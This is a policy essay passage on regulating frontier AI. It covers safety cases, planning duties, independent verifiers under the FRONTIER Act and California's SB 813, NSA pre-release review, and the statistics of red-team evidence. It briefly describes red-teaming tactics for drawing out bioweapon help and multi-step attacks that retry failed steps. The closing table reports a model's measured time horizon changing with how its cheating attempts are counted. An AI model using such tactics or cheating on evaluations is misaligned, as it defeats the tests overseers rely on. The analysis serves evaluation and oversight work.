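The failings went well beyond one aircraft. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a later speech by Haddon-Cave (2017), lists a dozen faults in military safety cases, including excessive length, obscure language and outside consultants who might never have seen the equipment. Auditors tended to check how a safety case had been produced and ignore whether it was right. When Lord Cullen investigated the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector told him that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

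Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended keeping them. He wanted them to be shorter, written in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and renamed "risk cases" to discourage authors from assuming the aircraft was safe. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations and rejected four, including the new name, according to *5 Years On from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the UK Military Aviation Authority, the regulator created in response to his review.

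### Arguing for a conclusion already held

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the safety case format itself causes trouble. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) uses the term only for an argument for why a system is safe. People asked to make such an argument look for evidence that supports it and tend to overlook or explain away the rest, as happened with the Nimrod safety case. Leveson would have engineers start instead by searching for ways the system could cause an accident.

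A team told to show that a frontier model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon might ask a standard set of questions, record the refusals and stop. A team told to get as much of that help from the model as possible would rephrase the questions, split them into harmless-looking pieces and fine-tune the model. Both teams could produce a complete record, but a regulator would learn far more from the second team's.

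A good safety case can include the hostile search. The UK government manual recommends countering authors' bias by involving someone with the skill to challenge the claims, but the author still controls what that person sees first.

Leveson also claimed that some industries using safety cases, including offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, written during the American debate after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, called this a "bold statement". Zotov asserts almost the opposite, that the North Sea's recurring major accidents stopped once safety cases were introduced.

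Neither comparison is conclusive. Offshore oil drilling is more dangerous than most work, so a high accident rate does not show that safety cases increased accidents. Britain also changed its offshore regulator and its equipment rules after Piper Alpha, and disasters on that scale are too rare for a few decades without one to prove much. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases, concede that there is little empirical evidence of the benefits such cases deliver.

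### What happened to the pollution

Pollution is easier to study than disasters because factories emit it every year. Lori Bennear, an American environmental economist, studied pollution to test process duties in *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007).

Bennear studied laws in 14 states, including Massachusetts, that required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals. She used a federal register in which factories report their toxic releases, covering about 31,000 plants. She compared changes at plants subject to a planning law with changes at plants in states without one, to avoid attributing a nationwide fall in pollution to planning.

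Releases fell by about 30 per cent more where a planning law applied. With an effect of that size, a plant that would otherwise have cut its releases from 100,000 pounds a year to 80,000 would have cut them to roughly 56,000. This is a large effect for laws that did not require anyone to pollute less, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that planning duties produce only paperwork.

About six years after a state adopted its law, however, Bennear could no longer detect the effect. One plausible reason is that firms found cheap improvements, such as fixing leaks or buying less solvent, while making their first plans and had few left to find later.

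The factories also report these figures themselves. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper on similar plans, warns that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A plant has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a set amount. If it cuts its use from just above that amount to just below, its reported releases drop to zero even though its real ones have hardly changed. In a 2008 paper, Bennear estimated that this could account for up to 40 per cent of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts. That estimate can't be used directly to correct her earlier figure of 30 per cent, but it is a reason to suspect that figure is too high.

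Studies of process duties in other fields have found both successes and failures. In 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration required juice makers to identify hazards and control them, much as meat plants already did. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The Economic Impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year. Besides planning, producers had to reduce the most resistant dangerous microbe in the juice by a factor of 100,000, using a method of their choice.

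The chemical industry's own programme, Responsible Care, required managers to assess accident risks, write emergency plans and train employees, but did not specify technologies or a level of performance (Coglianese and Nash, 2006, *Management-Based Strategies*). King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members reduced their toxic releases more slowly than non-members. At the time, the trade association had no outside auditors and did not punish members that fell short.

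California's workplace rules offer the closest comparison between a document and the work it describes. Since 1991, every employer there has needed a written programme for preventing injuries. *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff et al., 2012) tracked injuries at workplaces after inspections. It found no effect on injuries when inspectors penalised an employer only for having no written programme. When inspectors found that an employer had failed to train workers, correct hazards or investigate accidents, injuries fell by more than 20 per cent over the next two years. Some of that fall may have happened anyway, because workplaces often improve after a bad year. Inspectors cited these failures in only about one inspection in twenty.

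### When a plan changes what people do

Process duties seem to work best when someone can measure the outcome, a competent person reads the plan, and a bad finding can stop the work. The American meat rules come closest to meeting all three conditions. The conditions are a reasonable guess about what matters, since they come from a handful of cases in very different industries.

The conditions also depend on one another. The ministry had the power to ground the Nimrods, but that power was useless while nobody had read the file carefully enough to know that the aircraft should be grounded. Even if someone at QinetiQ had read it carefully, the ministry would still have needed to listen. And without a measured outcome, a regulator with a persuasive document can go on believing that the system works until a disaster contradicts it, as the ministry did for as long as the Nimrods flew safely.

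AI regulators have no measure of catastrophic risk comparable to pounds of solvent. They could measure narrower things, such as how often safeguards block a new set of attacks, provided someone other than the developer chooses the attacks. Most existing laws do not require this.

The factories Bennear studied improved even though almost nothing in the planning laws could stop production, which suggests that a duty to look for problems can be enough when the remedy is cheap. A developer that has to write a test plan might discover that one of its products runs without the biology filter and turn the filter on that afternoon. But none of these studies gives much reason to think that a duty to plan would be enough to make a developer withhold a finished model that cost billions of dollars to build.

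## The case for naming the tester instead of the test

A developer that has spent billions of dollars on a model is badly placed to decide whether to withhold it, so a fourth group of reformers would give that decision to someone else. They want the law to specify who assesses a model, what access the assessor gets and what happens after a bad finding. The assessor would choose the tests and could replace them as models change, without waiting for legislators to amend the law.

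### Competing private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the private version of this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They thought legislatures and agencies lacked the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, while industry guidelines lacked democratic authority. Under their proposal, the government decides what outcome it wants, licenses private regulators and requires AI companies to buy the services of one of them. The private regulators compete to find better and cheaper ways to reach the outcome, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fail.

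For self-driving cars, the outcome might be a maximum number of crashes per million miles. One private regulator might inspect the software while another monitors every car on the road, and after a year or two the government could compare the crash rates under each. Catastrophic risk from AI has no comparable measure, so a private regulator whose approved models have caused no disaster may be good at its job or just lucky.

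Fathom, an American non-profit funded by philanthropists, has campaigned for laws based on this idea, which it calls independent verification. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so he prefers a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. Fathom sponsored California's SB 813 and welcomed the FRONTIER Act in Congress.

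### Two kinds of check in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. In June they had released a draft of almost 270 pages, which FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes. Neither chamber had passed the bill by October.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) separates an audit of compliance from an assessment of adequacy.

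| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Question | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Do the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
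| Who answers it | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | A licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Earliest start | One year after the bill becomes law | One year after the government licenses the first IVO with room for clients |

Suppose a developer's framework promises a biology test of 50 easy questions. The auditor checks whether the developer asked all 50, while the IVO must judge whether such an easy test is useful. Illinois's audit duty covers only the first check. The federal bill would require both checks for the largest developers, and the IVO would also assess the risks from unreleased models that a developer uses internally.

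### "Acceptable", as the bill defines it

An IVO would judge developers against a single standard, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", defined as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

One way to apply this is to compare expected values. Suppose an assessor expects a model to bring $200 billion in benefits and sees a 1 per cent chance that it will contribute to an attack costing $5 trillion. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model passes. Another assessor who puts the chance at 5 per cent gets an expected loss of $250 billion, so the model fails. Both assessors might have run the same tests on the same model, and no test would show which of them was right.

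Under this definition, the model in the example passes at 1 per cent even if a $10 million filter would halve the risk, because the bill requires only that benefits exceed risk, not that the developer take every precaution worth its cost. The definition also allows a more useful model to carry more risk. People accept the same trade-off with medicines, but patients usually take those risks for themselves, whereas the victims of an engineered epidemic might never have used the model.

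### Where the tests would come from

An organisation that wants a licence must send a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official. The plan must give the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" the organisation proposes to use. It must also explain how the organisation will keep its methods up to date and prescribe corrective action, and how well qualified its staff are. The Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses reach the acceptable level.

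This finding would be hard to make honestly, because evaluators cannot yet say which tests are adequate. An official could treat the word "ensure" as an aspiration and grant licences generously, or take it literally and grant none.

The Under Secretary must also write minimum requirements for assessments within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the Under Secretary's power to make rules "narrow", but the bill doesn't limit how detailed these requirements may be. They could list topics to cover, or they could prescribe Protocol B, the invented biology test, with its number of attempts and its pass mark. The bill therefore moves the choice between a prescribed test and a process duty from Congress to the Under Secretary, who can revise it by regulation.

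The main protection against stale or lazy testing is the power to take a licence away. The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke it on finding any of the following:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO has departed from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change has compromised its independence from the AI industry.
- Models that it verified have failed to reach the acceptable level.
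- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has broken its other duties under the bill.

An IVO can keep its licence after a model fails if it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. This gives IVOs a good reason to report problems, but it may also give them a reason to recommend every remedy they can think of, so that they can later point to the relevant one.

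The clause on obsolete methods is unusual because laws that prescribe tests rarely include a way to retire them. But the clause only works if someone notices that a method is obsolete, and the developers and IVOs best placed to notice may both prefer to keep the method they know.

### After a bad finding

Suppose an IVO finds that a model can guide a novice through building a working biological weapon. It sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate changes to the final text before officials see it. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do in response. The IVO then has seven days to say whether that is adequate, and the government receives both the response and the opinion within 30 days of the original report.

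The bill does not make release depend on any of this. It fines a developer up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or filing no response, but sets no penalty for rejecting the IVO's advice. The Under Secretary's regulations could add circumstances in which corrective action becomes mandatory. Unless they do, a developer could reply that it disagrees, publish the redacted report and carry on.

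The Secretary of Commerce has the stronger power. If the IVO decides the model poses an *imminent* catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as "present or impending", it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend the model for up to 45 days with a provisional order, then for 90 days at a time with a final order. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and breaking one wilfully can lead to ten years in prison.

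That leaves a wide gap between giving advice and intervening in an emergency. A model with weak safeguards might fail to meet the acceptable level long before anyone could call a disaster imminent. Fathom has asked for more ways to make companies fix such problems early. If the hypothetical developer documented its dangerous result and released the model anyway, the FRONTIER Act would ensure that a competent outsider and the government knew, and would let the government intervene if it judged the danger imminent. This is much more than a duty to document, but less than the power to approve or refuse a release.

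### California's commission disappears

SB 813 went through several designs before Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. In the early versions, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. At first, a developer sued over harm from a certified model would have had a complete defence. A later version replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care.

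By June 2026 the bill would have had a public body write the standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a seven-member commission that would have published two kinds of standard. A "minimum compliance standard" would have set out how to judge whether a system met state law, and an "advanced safety standard" would have set out how to judge whether it went well beyond state law. IVOs would have applied the advanced standards, which had to cover foreseeable misuse, the adequacy of safeguards and whether the remaining risk was appropriate. The commission would have reviewed all its standards every year.

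The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to write standards for medicine, banking, transport and everything else that uses AI. It also complained that the bill did not specify whether the commission had to follow the state's normal rulemaking procedure, with public comment and court review.

The enacted law has no commission. By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for designating an IVO, the application requirements and the procedure for removing an IVO. The agency must consider existing standards, but it need not write any standard for judging a model. The law uses the same words as the FRONTIER Act to have applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, but it does not require the California agency to find them adequate.

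A small change to the definition of a "covered AI audit" had a similar effect. An earlier version defined it as an audit that assesses whether a system meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final text defines it as an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law, which an auditor can examine without testing the model.

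The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but sets no date for designating the first IVO, and no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit as relevant, but not conclusive, if the audit followed a standard identified under the law. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme both a landmark and voluntary.

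A companion law regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California must open a public register of AI auditors by the start of 2029, and from then on auditors must register before selling or conducting a covered audit. The register will let clients and the public identify auditors and report misconduct, but the law does not specify how to test a model.

Other states may follow. The Virginia General Assembly told its technology commission to report on IVOs by 1 November 2026. If the commission favours using them, it must also assess whether a licensing scheme would be feasible.

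### When the government does the testing

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, thinks private testers can help developers but cannot replace the government, because they lack capacity and security clearances. Clearances matter most when testing for weapons risks, because an assessor who is not cleared to know which steps in making a pathogen are hardest, or which cyberattacks the intelligence agencies fear, will struggle to write tests for them.

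President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 relies on developers' consent. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order directs agencies to set up a scheme under which developers can let the government examine a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that the scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance. A developer can decline to take part, or take part and still release a model that worries the testers.

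Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would make the examination compulsory. He announced it in September 2026, as New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reported, and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The bill is now before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

Before releasing a covered model or a substantially modified version, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for this review and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model.

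If the government doesn't finish in time, however, the developer may release the model. This protects companies from an agency that delays for months without giving a reason. But a staff shortage, or three developers submitting models in the same week, could let a dangerous model through untested, so safety depends partly on the agency's budget. Congress could have required approval however long it took, but then a staff shortage would have stopped safe models too.

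The Senate negotiators who want a duty of care for AI firms have discussed using government auditors to check whether developers meet it. Stan's 2026 report described a negotiation, so the auditors' methods and powers could still change.

Anthropic has moved towards compulsory testing. In 2024 the company said it was not yet obvious what testing regime would be appropriate or effective, according to the California committee's analysis. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted qualified third parties to test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. The company's accompanying policy framework would have evaluators publish their disagreements with a developer's risk report. In September Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to AI companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI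 have both promised to do so.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders take effect as soon as the Secretary serves them. Anthropic's draft bill would be slower to use because a judge must agree first.

| Proposal | Who tests | What a bad finding can lead to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Nothing binding | Issued; agencies are to set up the scheme |
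| American AI Security Act | NSA | A delay until the developer carries out recommendations, unless the government misses its deadline | In two House committees since November 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private IVO | Published advice, or an emergency order if the risk is imminent | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Senate talks | Government auditors | A block on the model | Under negotiation |
| Anthropic's framework and draft bill | Qualified third party | A block, if a federal judge agrees | Company proposals |
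| SB 813 | Designated private IVO, if the developer wants one | Evidence in a lawsuit | Takes effect in January 2027; designation rules due by 2028 |

### The Federal Reserve's changing recession

American bank regulation already names a tester and lets it change the test. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the Federal Reserve, the central bank, to test whether the largest banks could survive a severe recession. The statute does not describe the recession, so the Fed writes a new hypothetical one every year.

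In the 2024 test, unemployment rose to 10 per cent, house prices fell by 36 per cent and commercial property prices by 40 per cent. In the 2025 test, unemployment again peaked at 10 per cent, but house prices fell by 33 per cent and commercial property prices by 30 per cent. Banks send the Fed detailed data on their loans and investments, and the Fed uses its own models to estimate how much each bank would lose.

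The result helps determine how much capital the bank must hold. Suppose a bank's capital, roughly the money its shareholders would lose before anyone else did, equals 12 per cent of its risk-weighted assets and falls to 9 per cent in the imaginary recession. The Fed adds that fall of 3 percentage points and an allowance for a year of dividends to a basic requirement of 4.5 per cent. The bank must then hold at least 7.5 per cent plus the allowance in normal times, or face limits on dividends and bonuses.

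In the Fed's bank stress tests, the law sets the tester and the consequence, a regulation sets the formula, and the scenarios change. This works partly because everyone agrees that capital is what should be measured, and because the Fed has records of how loans performed in earlier recessions. An AI assessor has no agreed measure and no comparable records.

Changing the scenario every year does not ensure that it includes the right danger. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. It was not yet due for a Fed stress test, but the test would not have covered rising rates. The Fed's main scenarios in 2022 and 2023 had interest rates falling, as they usually do in a recession.

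For years the Fed published its scenarios but kept much of its modelling secret. Its officials feared that banks would otherwise design their portfolios around the models' weaknesses, much as a developer might train an AI model on leaked test questions. Banks replied that they could not plan when a secret calculation determined how much capital they needed. In December 2024 several trade groups, including the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, sued the Fed for adopting the models and scenarios without the public comment that federal law requires for rules.

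The Fed had announced the day before that it would seek comment on changes, and in October 2025 it proposed to publish the models and invite comment on each year's scenarios. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who had led its bank supervision, opposed the proposal. Secrecy had lasted more than a decade, but it became harder to defend once the results directly affected each bank's requirements. An AI assessor whose secret test can stop a release worth billions should expect a similar lawsuit much sooner.

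### Boeing's own inspectors

Amodei takes the Federal Aviation Administration as a model for AI regulation. The FAA is also the best-known cautionary example of a regulator letting others do its work. It has long delegated much of the certification of new aircraft, and Boeing employees checked Boeing's work on the agency's behalf.

The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the nose down without the pilot's command. It relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 a faulty reading set it off on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and in March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

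Late in the design, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. An international review for the FAA found in 2019 that Boeing had not fully updated the certification documents and that the agency's staff knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would react to a fault within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and called the outcome catastrophic. House committee investigators found that some of Boeing's delegates had known about this result and had not told the FAA.

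Boeing's delegates were appointed to think like the regulator, but the company decided their pay and promotion. In an internal survey from 2016, 39 per cent of the delegates who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve each delegate individually and prohibiting companies from interfering with the delegates' work. It kept delegation because the FAA could not hire enough engineers to do everything itself. The FAA had taken back the job of issuing safety certificates for each new MAX in 2019, and it began sharing that job with Boeing again in September 2025.

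An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would be a separate organisation, which removes the most obvious flaw in Boeing's arrangement, but it could still miss changes to what it assessed. Boeing changed MCAS after the regulators had formed their view of it, and AI developers change their models constantly. The bill gives IVOs access to records, staff and systems on request, but an IVO has to know that a change has happened before it can ask about it. An IVO must report within seven days of learning that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.

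### Who pays the assessor

The objection supporters find hardest to answer is that IVOs would depend financially on the companies they assess. Only a handful of companies are large enough to need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act, and each would choose and pay its own. An IVO with three clients that fails one of them could lose a third of its income, and the other two might reconsider using it.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much this matters. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes the experiment, which instead assigned auditors to some factories at random. These auditors earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others would recheck some of their readings. They were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the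 legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

The FRONTIER Act adopts part of this. The Under Secretary can order a fresh assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings, and must write rules on conflicts of interest and funding. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress each year on whether IVOs were independent. But the bill does not assign assessors at random or pay them from a common fund. Anthropic's framework suggests pooled or government funding, which would be an easy improvement because the money would be collected from so few developers.

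California weakened its rules for auditors while drafting AB 1405. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they take part in the audit. An auditor could therefore apply to the company within days of signing a favourable report, unless regulations or the general rule against impaired independence prevented it.

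### Too few people to do the work

In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They had an interest in saying so, but Gottheimer, who wants more regulation, also doubts the capacity of private testers.

The FRONTIER Act does not require adequacy assessments until a year after the government licenses an IVO that can take clients, so developers will not have to hire an assessor that does not exist. It also lets IVOs subcontract specialised work, so a general assessor could hire virologists for the biology tests while remaining responsible for the result. But if no applicant qualifies for a licence, the assessments will never be required. If only one qualifies, every large developer will have to use it, and the Under Secretary will find it very hard to revoke its licence.

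The bill also tries to attract assessors by shielding them from lawsuits. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms would risk being sued for billions over a model they had not built. But the shield also covers negligence, so a careless IVO would risk little beyond its licence and reputation. Freedman's verifiers would be accountable for real-world results almost entirely to one official rather than to the people harmed.

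### Discretion and appeal

Appointing an assessor also gives someone a great deal of power to decide what "acceptable" means. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer facing an emergency order could get a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify it, and could later challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. The court could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, but it generally could not review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, so for up to 45 days a developer's main recourse would be to the department that had stopped its model.

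An assessor that is too lenient would be harder to challenge. Under the bill, the public could not appeal a favourable report and would see only a redacted version. State attorneys general who opt in could ask the Under Secretary to review redactions that seemed too broad, and officials could examine the full report or order another assessment. These checks all depend on someone in government suspecting that the assessor was wrong.

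Detailed minimum requirements would make both kinds of mistake easier to correct. If two IVOs had to give a model the same tools and the same number of attempts, an official could see that one had tested it less thoroughly, and a developer could show that one had treated it unfairly. But each requirement would take a choice away from the assessor, and the Under Secretary would have to keep revising the requirements as models changed.

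## What a test result can show about a model

A rule that gave every assessor the same tools and number of attempts would make assessments easier to compare, but it would protect the public only if models that pass are safer than models that fail. Supporters of prescribed tests depend most on that difference, because their pass mark has to predict what a model will do after release. Those who prefer process duties or appointed assessors can accept an uncertain result, as long as someone competent interprets it.

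### Ten thousand clean answers

Suppose a developer puts 10,000 dangerous requests to its model and the model refuses them all. If the model fails with probability *p* each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which a clean result would be only 5 per cent likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for a small *p* gives

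*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that its model fails in no more than 3 cases out of 10,000, or 0.03 per cent. The true rate may be zero, but the test gives the developer no way to tell. If people make 100 million similar requests a day, a rate of 0.03 per cent means 30,000 failures a day.

How much this matters depends on the failure. A company might tolerate 30,000 rude answers a day. Far fewer people ask for help with a biological weapon, but one complete answer to the wrong person could lead to a catastrophe.

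*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a released model often receives orders of magnitude more queries than its testers tried, so failures too rare to appear in testing can still appear in use. It proposes measuring the risk of each test query on a continuous scale, rather than only recording whether the model failed, and extrapolating from how that measure grows with the number of queries. Developers could then forecast rare failures without running billions of tests, but only if the test queries resemble the real ones.

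The 3/*n* rule has the same limitation. Someone who wants a weapon will try subtler requests, so 10,000 blunt questions are poor evidence about that person's chances of success. The trials may also not be independent. If the 10,000 requests are 50 questions with minor changes of wording, the developer has learned much less than the formula implies.

Asking each question once can also mislead, because a model may refuse a request and then answer the same request when asked again. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures at a rate of about 5.5 per cent even with the models' randomness setting at zero. If a prompt fails that often, a tester who tries it three times has an 84 per cent chance of seeing no failures.

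*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies AI agents that have to reach several milestones, finds that a clean test record puts a limit on the risk of a whole campaign only if the assessor also has a model of what an attacker loses with each failure. Suppose a harmful task has five steps and the agent succeeds at each step one time in ten. It will complete all five in a row about once in 100,000 runs, so 10,000 full runs would very probably all fail. But an attacker who can save the work after each step and retry only the next one would need about 50 attempts at single steps to finish the task.

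### When a clean result is good evidence

Clean results have some value as evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a result should change an assessor's mind about whether a model fails at some worrying rate or at half that rate.

Suppose an assessor thinks a model is equally likely to be the better or the worse kind, and then sees no failures on 520 harmful prompts, the number in the public set AdvBench. If the worrying failure rate is 1 in 100, the assessor should now be about 93 per cent sure that the model is the better kind. If it is 1 in 1,000, the assessor should be only 56 per cent sure, and at 1 in 100,000 the test has hardly any value. Kaur compared eight sets of tests with this standard and judged current benchmarks adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

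A pass mark can therefore work well for common faults. If 93 per cent of 1,000 sampled answers are acceptable under China's standard for generative AI, the sampling error is about 1.6 percentage points either way. The assessor can be confident that the model would score above the 90 per cent pass mark on that bank of questions, although the questions may be too easy.

Skilled testers can get more evidence from fewer attempts. Kaur imagines a team that would break 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If that team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is acceptable improve ninefold. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 questions to provide the same evidence when the worrying failure rate is 1 in 1,000. But if the team could also break 90 per cent of acceptable models, a single failure would not help distinguish the two kinds of model. A published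 success rate for attacks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the same attacks succeed against a safer model.

These percentages are illustrative. Measuring them for a real team would require a set of models that experts already know to be dangerous and a matching set they know to be safe. Without these sets, a regulator choosing between assessors has to judge them by their reputation and past work.

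### A million years of test flights

Aviation engineers faced the same statistical problem. Designers of critical flight systems often had to aim for a failure probability of around one in a billion. Two papers published in 1993 argued that no feasible amount of testing could show that software met this target.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and a single failure is too little data for a reliable estimate.

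The two NASA researchers also examined ways to shorten the wait. Engineers can fix each bug as it appears, plot how fast the failure rate falls and extrapolate. For one experimental program, this approach would have required removing 23 bugs, and finding the last would have taken about 340,000 years. Engineers can also write several versions of a program and choose the output by majority vote, which greatly improves reliability if the versions fail independently. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same problem could arise when a developer uses one AI model to check another, since the two may have learned from similar data.

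Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, gave a simpler rule. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it survives another *s* hours is

*t* ÷ (*t* + *s*).

An observer who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failure can expect an even chance of another 1,000. To expect an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer must already have watched a billion. Good prior reasons to trust the program, such as a simple design or a long record with similar products, can justify the same confidence after less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from those reasons and little from the test.

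Mechanical engineers can often generalize from a test to conditions they did not test. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold five, and engineers can build it to carry far more than its expected load. Software fails on particular combinations of inputs, so success under harsh conditions does not guarantee success under mild ones. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and part of the earlier evidence then no longer applies. Frontier models have both problems, and their developers change them far more often than aircraft manufacturers change flight software.

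The aviation standard of the time did not set a numerical failure rate for software, because its drafters did not trust the available methods of measuring one. It called for good practice and documentation instead, which Littlewood and Strigini considered insufficient. DO-178C, a later version of that standard, imposes detailed process duties partly because nobody could run the test that regulators would have liked to require.

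In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini still held their main position. Cheap computing had made it possible to simulate far more testing, but engineers now had to ask whether they could trust the test harness and their method of deciding which outputs were correct. They also warned against retreating into "compliance-based schemes", which give people little incentive to learn what works.

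That later point applies to AI more directly than the million years do. Under the 3/*n* rule, showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes three billion trials without a failure. At an assumed price of one cent per answer, those trials would cost $30 million, which a frontier developer could afford. The developer would find it much harder to write three billion realistic attempts at misuse, and to find graders who could reliably spot the few answers that would help someone cause harm.

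Littlewood and Strigini also described a way to reduce the proof needed. Under British guidelines for nuclear power, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed a lower failure rate to be safe, it had to have a separate safety mechanism as well. Lawmakers could similarly decline to count on an AI model's good behaviour beyond what testers can measure, and require other protection against the remaining risk.

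### One model, several scores

Before applying these formulas, a tester has to decide how to run the model and what counts as a failure. Results from 2026 show how much a test's outcome depends on those decisions.

| Model and measure | Tester's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 puzzles | Official harness | 13.3% |
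| | Harness with two memory settings switched on | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks | Cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours |
| | Cheating attempts left out | 71 hours |
| | Cheating counts as success | Over 270 hours |

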